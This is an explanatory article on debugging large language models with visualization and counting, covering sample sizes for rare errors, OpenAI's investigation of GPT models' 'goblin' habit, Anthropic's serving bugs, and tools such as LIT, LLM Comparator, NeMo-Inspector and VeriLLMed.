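# Using visualization to debug large language models

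## What a language model computes and what counts as a fault in it

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Chatbots and coding assistants repeat this calculation to produce their answers. Debugging a model means finding out why it produces wrong or unwanted text, then changing whatever is responsible. Developers can read the code of ordinary software, but a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process sets. Developers therefore study the model's output and the numbers it computes while producing that output, though there is far too much of both to read in full.

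Visualization methods put many of these items into a single view, such as a chart of how often an unwanted output occurs, a map of test questions, or a plot of activity inside the model. Researchers have built many such tools, but it is less clear how often the tools have led anyone to a real fault. Judging that requires some knowledge of what the tools plot and what counts as a fault.

### From a sentence to the next token

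Before a language model processes the unfinished sentence "The capital of Turkey is", software cuts it into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A short common word is usually one token, so this sentence has about five. Other words become several tokens. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on as the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

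Each of these numbers picks out one row of a large table. That row, itself a list of numbers, is the token's embedding. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the list has 4,096 entries. The model keeps one list for each token, and every layer adds to the numbers in it. Gaperon has 32 layers, each with two parts.

One part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. At "is", a head calculates a weight for every position up to that point, with the weights summing to one. It takes the weighted average of the lists at those positions, multiplies the average by a learned matrix and adds the result to the list at "is". A head that puts most of its weight on "Turkey" thus carries information about Turkey to the end of the sentence. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose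 list may start with traces of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" appears earlier in the text.

The rest of the layer consists of neurons, which work on one position at a time. A neuron multiplies the numbers in the list by weights of its own, sums the products and applies a fixed function g to the sum:

activation = g(x · w_in)

Here x is the list at that position and w_in is the neuron's incoming weights. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the incoming weights as a pattern detector. The neuron then multiplies its outgoing weights, w_out, by the activation and adds the product to x, so an activation of zero adds nothing. Keller and Eisenmann equate a high activation with a high impact on the output. This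 is roughly right, but the impact also depends on the outgoing weights, and a very active neuron changes little if those are tiny.

The 8-billion-parameter model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is small by current standards, but it has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons in total. Each neuron produces one activation per token, so five tokens produce about 2.3 million activations and a thousand-token answer produces about 459 million.

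After the last layer, the model uses only the list at the final position to predict the next token. Heads take information only from the current and earlier positions, so the final position is the only one that can draw on the whole sentence. The model multiplies that position's list by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary (about 128,000 in Llama 3), and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, for example 0.7 for "Ankara" and 0.2 for "Istanbul". Software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

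Heads and neurons all work by addition, so the score of "Istanbul" is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it out with one term for each head, one for each layer's neurons and one for the original embedding. These terms show how much each part added directly to the score of a wrong word, but not what it contributed through later layers.

In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text (15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model). In post-training, they adjust the same weights further so that the model follows instructions, produces answers people prefer, and improves at particular skills such as coding.

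### Errors, systematic errors and faults

An error is one wrong or unwanted output. "Istanbul" in the sentence above is an error, but one such error may be little evidence of a fault, because random sampling picks a token with probability 0.2 about one time in five.

A systematic error, or failure mode, is a set of errors that recur under a shared condition, such as a topic, a format or a user setting. For example, a developer might ask a model for the capital of every country. The model answers correctly for France and Japan, but gives Istanbul for Turkey, Sydney for Australia, Karachi for Pakistan and São Paulo for Brazil. The shared condition is that the capital is not the country's largest city.

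A fault is the cause of a systematic error, and it may be outside the model. At least four different faults could cause "Istanbul" to appear in the developer's results.

- The model. The training texts were sound, and after "Ankara is the capital of" the model does produce "Turkey". In the direction the developer asked, though, neurons that respond to large, famous cities add more to the score of "Istanbul" than other parts add to "Ankara". Real errors can have this shape: *Failure by Interference* (2025) attributes unbalanced parentheses to faulty mechanisms inside a model that outweigh sound ones.
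- The training data. Thousands of travel pages call a country's biggest city its capital, and the model has learned to continue text the way those pages do. Training a new model on the same pages would bring the error back.
- The serving software. The model gives "Ankara" the highest probability, but the code that picks the token loses it, and the runner-up comes out.
- The test. The script sent the model the wrong column of a spreadsheet, "What is the largest city in Turkey?", and compared the answers with a list of capitals. "Istanbul" was correct.

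Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a real case of the lost token. A bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the hardware, sometimes dropped the most probable token. In the same weeks, a misconfigured server gave high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English prompts. A routing error also sent some requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model at first and 16% in the worst hour. All three bugs were in the infrastructure around the models. Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the decline in quality, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes.

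In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (January 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues studied failures in open models, which people download and run themselves. They went through 5,302 issues on the official GitHub pages of the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models and kept 705 that described a confirmed failure. Two people independently labelled each one by symptom and cause. Crashes made up 61.1% of the failures. The most common cause, at a little over 45%, was the environment, which included incompatible library versions, too little memory, and trouble spreading a model over several processors. Users' own configuration caused another quarter. Yu and colleagues conclude that users struggle mainly with deployment and configuration, not with flaws in the models.

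Nobody needs a chart to notice a crash. The 239 cases in which the software ran and the output was wrong bear more closely on visual debugging, and their causes are distributed differently:

| Cause, as Yu and colleagues classify it | All failures | Wrong output only |
|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 320 | 69 |
| User configuration and usage | 181 | 70 |
| Bugs in the software | 101 | 63 |
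| Data and input, mostly reduced numerical precision | 83 | 37 |
| Unknown | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 705 | 239 |

Environment and configuration problems still account for 58% of the wrong outputs. Software bugs account for 14% of all failures but 26% of wrong outputs, and 41 of the 63 bugs behind wrong outputs were in the tokenizer or the code around it.

The study is weak evidence that faults in what the weights have learned are rare. Its classification has no category for them; the nearest, "core algorithm defect", refers to bugs in code, such as the routine that picks tokens. Yu and colleagues also excluded failures during pretraining, and people are probably more likely to open a GitHub issue when software breaks than when a model names the wrong capital city. The most common wrong outputs in the study were meaningless text, with 94 cases, and endless repetition, with 46. The study therefore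 gives developers good reason to check the tokenizer, library versions and settings before suspecting the weights, at least when the output is garbled. In the data, which end in April 2025, wrong outputs also rose from 20.8% of the reports for Qwen to 40.1% for its successor Qwen2.5, and from 14.0% for Llama 2 to 29.4% for Llama 3.

### Four claims a debugging result can make

Someone who reports having found a fault may be claiming any of four things. In rising order of strength, they are:

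1. The errors recur. The developer runs the capitals test several times, and "Istanbul" comes back more often than a stray random draw would explain.
2. The errors share a condition. They gather in one slice of the test (a subset with a common property), here the countries whose capital is not the largest city, and are clearly rarer elsewhere.
3. A named part or training step causes them. Switching off certain neurons, say, or leaving the travel pages out of training, makes the errors go away.
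4. A change removes them on new data. After the repair the error rate falls on countries and wordings that nobody used in the search for the fault.

These can be called recurrence, condition, cause and repair. Their order is based largely on a ladder of evidence that *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Observation can establish that two things occur together. To learn whether one affects the other, someone has to change the first and see what happens to the second. Even then, the result holds only for the conditions of the experiment. For example, an edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests on the tested prompts may fail on a new trick, and other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. The paper cites earlier work in which edits to a model stopped working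 once the researchers rephrased the prompt. This is why repair is kept separate from cause.

A picture alone can support, at most, the claim that errors recur and share a condition. Suppose the developer draws a bar chart of the model's errors, with a tall bar for countries whose capital is not their largest city and a short bar for the rest. With enough questions and repeats, the chart is good evidence of both. But big-city neurons, misleading travel pages and the wrong spreadsheet column would each produce those two bars. Of the four faults, only the lost token would look different, because it would also spoil the answers for France, whose capital is its largest city. The developer can use the chart to narrow the search, but not to decide whether to edit the model, clean the data or fix the script.

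Plots of the model's internal activity have the same problem. Suppose a plot shows that one neuron is highly active whenever the answer is wrong. The neuron may be pushing the model towards the big city, or it may be responding to a choice that earlier layers have already made, in which case switching it off would change nothing. The same doubt applies to labelled features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations in terms of concepts. If the developer switches the neuron off and plots the error rate before and after, the experiment provides evidence about cause, and the developer could report it equally well by giving the two error rates in a sentence.

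Researchers fairly often claim more than their evidence supports. Keller and Eisenmann describe a simple classifier that uses activations from layer 12 of a Llama model to predict, with 94% accuracy, whether a statement is true. They infer that the model determines the truth of a statement in its early to middle layers, even when its output is wrong. By the standard of Joshi and colleagues, this result shows that truth can be read from the activations but doesn't establish whether later layers use it. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims with the evidence behind them and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to unreliable findings.

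A developer who wants to trace a fault to one stage of training needs copies of the model from before and after that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes six stages: pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts for the base model, then supervised finetuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. The developers of the earlier OLMo 2 7B released a copy after each stage of post-training, and *Represented but misread* (2026) uses those copies to follow a change in the model from stage to stage.

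Product teams deal with the same four claims, about recurrence, condition, cause and repair. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes complaints that answers had got worse. These were at first hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, so even recurrence was in doubt. As for the condition, the trouble affected the coding tool Claude Code and two related products, but not the programming interface to the same models. Anthropic eventually traced the trouble to three separate changes. To get evidence about cause for one of them, its engineers removed lines from the tool's standing instructions to the model and measured the effect of each. They found a 3% drop on one evaluation and withdrew an instruction that had capped final answers at about 100 words. On repair, Anthropic says it has resolved the issues but gives no error rate on fresh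 tasks from after the fix.

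## Why some faults show only across thousands of outputs

Suppose a model makes a certain error in one answer out of every thousand, and a developer reads 50 answers before release. The developer will probably see nothing wrong. If p is the rate of the error and the n answers are independent, the chance of meeting it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each answer independently has probability p of containing a fault, the chance that none of n answers contains it is (1 − p)^n, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1%, a developer who samples 50 answers has a 4.9% chance of getting at least one with the fault. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 answers.

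| Rate of the error | Chance of meeting it in 50 outputs | In 500 | In 5,000 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 99% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 29,956 |

If a test of n outputs finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Fifty error-free outputs are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%.

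Even a reader who finds the error has only one example, which could be a random fluke. Five examples may be enough to start looking for what they have in common. If the error occurs in 0.1% of outputs, a reader needs about 9,150 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least five. The formula also gives only the chance that the outputs contain the error, and someone reading their two-thousandth answer may miss it.

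Independence between outputs is a strong assumption. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always triggers the error and the others never do. The average error rate is still 0.1%, but a developer who runs 50 prompts 100 times each has only a 5% chance of seeing the error in the 5,000 outputs, because it appears only if one of the 50 prompts triggers it. With 5,000 different prompts, the chance is 99%.

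*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives each query its own elicitation probability, the share of repeated samples in which it produces the unwanted behaviour. If query i has probability p_i, the chance of at least one bad output from n queries is one minus the product of all the terms (1 − p_i). According to the paper, evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The deployed query most likely to produce the behaviour is therefore probably not in the test set.

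Jones and colleagues estimate the worst case by extrapolating from a smaller test set. They convert each query's probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores. In theory, the highest score among n queries should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of n, so they fit a line to those ten points and extend it. They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The method is useful for known dangers, but only if someone has already thought to define the behaviour.

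### Comparing two versions of a model

Often the developer wants to know whether an error has become more common since the last version. Take a hypothetical rise from 0.10% to 0.275%. A standard approximation for the number of outputs needed from each version is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84. The first of these numbers limits false alarms to 5% when the rate has not changed (the 5% level), and the second gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% power). The answer is roughly 9,600 outputs from each version, containing on average about 10 errors from the old one and 26 from the new. With only 1,000 from each, the expected counts are one and about three, and roughly one time in four the worse version would show no more errors than the better one.

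Small differences in error rates take many outputs to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.152% takes about 73,000 outputs from each version. Changes in the rate of common errors are much easier to detect, and a rise from 1% to 2.75% takes only about 940.

Nobody will read 19,200 answers to compare two versions, so a program has to do the counting, and somebody has to tell it what to count. It could count everything, but a developer who compares thousands of rates will get false alarms by chance. The same problem comes up again with dataset slices.

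### Faults that consist only of a frequency

In the examples so far, each bad output has been bad by itself, like "Istanbul" as the capital of Turkey. Some faults produce no outputs that are bad by themselves. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collects phrases that users had received from ChatGPT, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins". One such phrase is at worst a matter of taste. A reviewer who marks each answer as acceptable or not would accept it, and could keep accepting similar phrases across 10,000 answers. The fault shows only when somebody counts how often "goblins" appears and compares the count with a reference, such as the count from an earlier model.

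A larger sample does not help a reviewer detect a verbal habit if they still score answers one at a time. The fault is how often the habit occurs, which can only be measured across many outputs. A reviewer can recognise a rare factual error, by contrast, in the first answer that contains it.

### OpenAI's goblin investigation

*Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI traced this habit. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar in conversation. OpenAI investigated specific verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include both words in the check. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

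OpenAI does not give the underlying rates. If each word had initially appeared in 0.10% of answers, these would be the two comparisons worked out above, which need about 9,600 and 73,000 answers from each version. ChatGPT produces that many answers very quickly, but no one reads nearly that many. At the time, OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

With GPT-5.4, users and employees noticed a bigger rise in creature words such as "goblin". In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, a thread on the forum Hacker News, the user pants2 estimated that the word appeared in over half of their conversations, and counted three goblins in four consecutive messages. OpenAI ran another analysis and this time found that creature words were especially common among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles in ChatGPT. Under that setting, the model received a system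 prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) to act as a playful, nerdy mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". They averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest. OpenAI argued that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly.

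The system prompt partly accounts for the whimsy, but not for the increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI looked at how the models were trained. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. A reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

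That still left a third of the goblins, the ones outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked mentions over the course of training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same relative proportion, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one condition to the other. It also describes a loop that could have helped:

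1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic.
3. The model produces the tic more often during training.
4. Developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples for supervised finetuning.
5. The model learns the tic again from those examples.

A search of the finetuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The word "frog" looked suspect too, but most of its uses turned out to be legitimate. Establishing that required reading the sentences, because a word count could not have shown how the word was used.

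OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward from training and filtered out training data that contained creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had the Nerdy personality, yet its mentions of creatures rose again compared with GPT-5.4, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, gremlins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query.

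### The goblins and the four claims

The evidence for recurrence is strong. OpenAI saw the increase in its own traffic over several releases, and *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provides some outside confirmation. It quotes Arena, a service that also carries traffic to GPT models and plotted their use of "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words over time. Arena called the phenomenon real and said it had no instruction against gremlins on its side.

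The evidence for a shared condition is nearly as good, since a 78-fold difference in ChatGPT's traffic is very unlikely to be a sampling accident. Part of the difference may come from the users, though, because people who pick a personality called Nerdy may ask more often about fantasy games, where goblins are expected. Running the same prompts with the setting on and off would separate the effect of the personality from that of the users. OpenAI compared samples with and without the Nerdy prompt during training, but it reports only how fast the two rates grew, not how far apart they were.

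The cause is less certain. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the reward may have favored the general tone rather than the word itself. OpenAI could check this by replacing "goblin" with a dull noun and scoring the answer again. The 76.2% is also hard to interpret without the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. Something else in training, rather than transfer, could have raised both rates together. A second training run without the Nerdy reward would test this directly, but OpenAI reports no such run.

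OpenAI's explanation is still the most likely one available, because it fits the reward scores, the training curves and the contents of the finetuning data. The fall in GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins after mid-March adds little support, because OpenAI attributes it to the retirement of the setting, which makes it evidence about the setting rather than about the reward that shaped the weights.

There is no published evidence that the fault has been repaired. OpenAI gives no counts from a model trained after it removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 was too far along to benefit from those changes, and the Codex instruction suppresses the words without removing their cause.

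Apart from Arena's plot and the users' anecdotes, all of this comes from the company's own account, which omits the totals an outsider would need to check the percentages. The account is fairly clear, though, that people noticed the habit first and the counts then measured and located it. Users complained, a researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for a count, and employees spotted the habit's return in GPT-5.5.

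### A search with ten outputs at a time

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also shows how a small sample can mislead someone who already knows what to look for. Its author spent about an hour trying to get five GPT models to mention goblins, with ten outputs for each combination of model, prompt and setting. When asked what they would want to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in 2 of 50 answers without a system prompt and in none of 50 with the Codex system prompt. GPT-5.5, the model that had prompted the fuss, produced none.

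Ten outputs without a goblin are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%, so these zeros rule out very little. The author admitted that the study was superficial, but took the results as evidence against the popular theory that the goblins were an artefact of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and leaned instead towards a weak state that coding personas sometimes bring out. OpenAI later attributed the goblins to a reward used in reinforcement learning.

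More outputs might not have fixed the test, because three of its four prompts demanded a one-word answer, which left no room for the metaphors in which the habit appeared. One commenter, who had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humour, reported goblins and tiny hats every other turn. The rate depends on the prompts, so 10,000 outputs from poorly chosen prompts would have given a precise rate for those prompts but not for the ones where the habit appears.

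### Three server bugs that routine tests missed

OpenAI could search for a word, but the three infrastructure bugs that Anthropic described in September 2025 had no single symptom to count. The routing error began on 5 August, and the other two bugs arrived with updates on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how servers shared their load made the routing error much worse. Complaints spiked that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the change.

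Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and tries the update on a small group of servers or users. These checks were not enough, partly because Claude recovered from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy, and Anthropic says it relied on them too heavily. Each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the mixture resembled random variation. The routing error, for example, never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI, although it peaked at 16% elsewhere.

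The compiler bug could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next. Its behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or after and whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could open, particularly those that users had not reported, so they often could not read the outputs they needed.

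Averaging can make a fault like the routing error very hard to detect. Suppose Claude solves 70% of test tasks when requests go to the right server and 60% when they go to the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, as in early August, the overall success rate falls from 70% to 69.92%. According to the sample-size formula, Anthropic would need about 5 million tasks before the change and 5 million after to detect that fall. Comparing misrouted requests directly with the others would take about 350 of each, but someone would first have to suspect that the servers were the problem.

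Users were in some ways better placed to notice the fault, because each person sends many requests. About 30% of the Claude Code users active in the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, although the share of requests affected was much smaller. Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and Anthropic received contradictory reports.

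The growing frequency of those reports nevertheless led Anthropic to open the investigation. Later complaints about the Opus 3 model matched the compiler bug well enough for engineers to undo the update there too. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but undid the update there as a precaution. Anthropic has since added a check to its release process for unexpected characters, such as Thai in an English answer. It also developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

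Much the same thing happened in spring 2026 with the three changes to Claude Code mentioned earlier. Anthropic says that each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, and that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. One bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back, but it kept deleting reasoning on every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts a fresh session for each task would never trigger this bug.

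The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of evaluations showed the 3% drop. If the drop was from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it takes about 3,800 tasks per version by the formula above, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's staff were also using different builds from the public's. Before the company gave an explanation, a user named Stella Laurenzo published her own audit on GitHub, based on 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls.

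## Tools that show many outputs at once

A developer can check whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one by pasting outputs from both into a spreadsheet and reading them. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who build or study systems based on language models, all of whom read outputs by hand. Many used spreadsheets, and one start-up founder printed out a thousand outputs and marked the ones that worked. Researchers have since built interfaces that help people choose which outputs to read.

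### The parts of the interface

The largest part of the interface is usually a table with one row per example. Each row holds the prompt, the model's answer (or two answers, when the developer is comparing versions) and a score. Charts next to the table, such as a histogram of scores or a bar chart with one bar per topic, summarise the same rows.

The charts and the table share one selection. If the developer clicks the bar for coding prompts, the table shows only coding prompts and the other charts redraw for that subset. Filters do the same for a search term or a condition, such as answers under ten words. Some programs also search for suspicious subsets automatically. Tools often group similar texts too, usually by comparing their embeddings, so that the developer can look at ten groups before reading a thousand texts.

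For debugging, the most important step is going from a chart back to the rows behind it. A low bar may mean that the answers are bad or that the scoring is faulty, and the developer can only find out which by reading some of the answers. Docent and Inspect Scout let developers do the same with transcripts of agents' runs.

### From a low bar to a hypothesis

Suppose a team updates the model behind an office assistant and runs the old and new versions on 2,000 prompts in eight categories. Another language model picks the better answer in each pair. The new version wins 51% of the comparisons, which looks like a slight improvement.

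The bar chart by category shows that the new version wins between 50% and 56% of comparisons in seven categories, but only 91 of 240, or 38%, in "summarising documents". The 95% confidence interval for that category runs from about 32% to 44%. If the two versions were equally good in all eight categories, there would be about a one in three chance that at least one interval would miss 50% by luck, but a gap this large would still be very unlikely.

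The developer clicks the low bar. The table shrinks to 240 rows, and the most common reason in the chart of the judge's reasons for preferring the old version is now "covers more of the document". The developer sorts the rows by score and reads the worst twenty. In most of them, the new summary leaves out everything from the last few pages, and the documents are all long. So the developer adds a column for document length and splits the rows at 3,000 words. The new version wins 75 of 140 comparisons on the shorter documents (54%) and 16 of 100 on the longer ones (16%).

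The hypothesis is that the new version ignores the end of long documents. The developer has good evidence that the failures share a condition, but it comes from the same documents that suggested the hypothesis and needs to be checked on new ones. The cause is still unknown. The new model may have seen fewer long texts in training, or the serving software or test script may be cutting off its input. Counting the tokens that reach the model would help distinguish these causes. If the count stops at the same number for every long document, the cause is probably truncated input, not the model's weights.

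### Selecting examples and editing them

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) put most of these parts into one browser window in 2020. *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes a metrics table that recalculates accuracy for whatever the user selects, and a three-dimensional plot of embeddings that places similar examples close together. The user can also edit an example and rerun the model on it.

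Editing an input can test which words affect a model's prediction. In one case study, the team searched a set of film reviews for the word "not" and found that a model that labels reviews as positive or negative got all 56 matches right. They then edited one of the matches, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. These edits are evidence that both words affect the prediction for this review, which an accuracy figure could not show.

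A second case study measured a systematic error in a model that identifies whom a pronoun refers to. When the pronoun referred to a worker in an occupation where women hold under 25% of the jobs, the model was right for 83% of male pronouns and 37.5% of female ones. This is a real condition under which the model makes more errors, but the researchers chose a dataset built to test for gender bias, so they knew where to look.

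In the third example, a summarising model wrongly wrote that a cricket captain had been replaced "by former captain". LIT retrieved the 25 most similar training examples, which contained "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times. The training data is therefore a plausible cause, but only retraining without such examples would test this.

LIT's case studies use models such as BERT and T5, which predate today's chatbots. The tool could handle about 10,000 examples at once, too few to be sure of catching very rare errors. A small team at Google was actively developing it in 2020. The code for both LIT and Google's later LLM Comparator is public, but it's worth checking when either was last updated before using it.

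### Grouping the judge's reasons

The office-assistant example follows the layout of the tool presented in *LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024). The tool is designed to show when one model beats another, why, and how their answers differ. The category chart shows when one model beats the other. To show how the answers differ, the tool counts phrases that are more frequent in one model's answers, and users can write small functions, for example to detect bulleted lists.

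The "why" comes from the judge, which rates each pair of answers on a seven-point scale and explains its rating. Judges can be swayed by which answer comes first, so the software collects several ratings per pair, half of them with the order swapped, and averages them. It then groups the explanations:

1. A language model reads a sample of up to 200 short reasons and proposes three to five labels, such as "is more concise".
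2. The software compares embeddings and assigns each reason to every label that is similar enough. A reason can have several labels or none.
3. The language model proposes further labels for the leftover reasons, and the process repeats until there are ten.

In a test on ten pairs of models, the ten labels covered only 43% of the judge's reasons on average. The chart omitted the rest, and a reason that applies to a few bad answers is especially likely to be omitted. The grouping was still more accurate than two standard methods. Its overlap with a reference grouping was 0.63, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 and 0.19 for the other two. Another model produced the reference grouping, and it agreed with human labels on 91% of a sample.

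The chart also includes the judge's mistakes. One engineer who tried the tool hid the scores, read the answers and guessed what the judge had decided, which is an easy way to check whether the judge's reasons can be trusted.

### Lining up many answers to one prompt

A judge that compares answers in pairs may never flag a model's verbal habit. Gero and colleagues' interface, also from 2024, makes repetition visible by showing tens of answers to the same prompt together. They built it as a research prototype on ChainForge, an open-source tool.

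Their algorithm compares every pair of sentences by the number of words they share, relative to the sentences' length. It groups sentences that have similar wording and appear at a similar point in their answers, if at least 70% of the sentences in the group come from different answers. Users can view the answers in a grid, where matching sentences have the same colour, or list the sentences group by group, with repeated words in grey. A sentence that has no colour or is alone in its group is likely to be unique to one answer.

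In eight case studies, people tried this on their own work. A model auditor saw the same phrases recur in answers about different historical events and writers, where a better-informed model should have written more distinct answers. In another session, answers from the model Falcon 7B repeated so many whole sentences that the user could pick out the unusual ones from the uncoloured text alone. The method failed on stories and poems because the answers varied too much for anything to match. It could also miss a habit like ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which appeared in a different sentence each time.

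### Faults in the data and the answer key

NVIDIA's NeMo-Inspector is for developers who train models on text written by other models. In *NeMo-Inspector*, Gitman, Gitman and Bakhturina (2025) used it on GSM-Plus, a set of school maths problems made by altering existing ones, for example by changing the numbers. They had a Llama model solve each problem 50 times and defined "persistence" as the number of times it gave its most frequent answer.

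When a problem has low accuracy and high persistence, the answer key may be wrong. For example, the model might give the same "wrong" answer 45 times out of 50. When Gitman and colleagues sorted the problems this way, they found that some of the top ten contained two question marks, so it was unclear which question the model should answer. A side-by-side view of altered and original problems also showed some pairs with identical solutions, where the key accepted only one of them.

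They report that cleaning reduced the share of low-quality samples from 46.99% to 19.51%. The decimals are misleading, because they checked only ten samples for each of the eight kinds of alteration, all from problems the model had got wrong. A reduction is believable, but its size is quite uncertain.

In a second case, the team looked at errors in models that solve maths problems partly by writing code. About 26% of the issues in code-based solutions came from code that failed to run. Generating the code again after a failure raised accuracy on a competition maths benchmark by 1.92%. Other solutions reasoned correctly but made arithmetic mistakes, so the team rewrote the training data to do one operation at a time. A Llama model trained on the new data gained 4.17% on school maths problems. Most work on such tools doesn't go as far as testing repairs and measuring the results. However, the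 team measured these gains on the same two benchmarks where it had studied the errors, and other ways of reading the outputs might have led to the same repairs.

### Checking medical reasoning against a knowledge graph

A developer without medical training may not recognise a bad diagnostic step even after finding it. VeriLLMed, from April 2026, compares the model's reasoning with a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relations between them. Xiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLLMed*, gave GPT-5-mini 530 diagnosis questions from medical exams and had it write its reasoning as a chain of concepts. For each question, software also finds short paths through the graph from the symptoms to the correct diagnosis. It then looks for three types of error:

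- Missing error: the model leaves out a concept that leads to the correct diagnosis and not to the one it chose.
- Relation error: the model steps between two concepts that no path in the graph connects.
- Branch error: the model steps from a concept that can lead to the correct diagnosis to one that cannot.

A heat map shows where errors cluster in the graph, and the user can select a region and inspect individual cases. One user selected a region where accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 81.5% overall, and found that fever was the concept the model most notably left out. In the cases where it left out fever, the model tended to diagnose infections when the patient had something else, often an immune disorder. The user added a few worked examples of non-infectious illness to the prompt and ran the questions again. The model corrected all eight wrong answers that fitted the pattern, and overall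 accuracy rose to 84.3%. A second user found that the model linked itching too readily to skin disease, and his examples raised accuracy to 85.5%.

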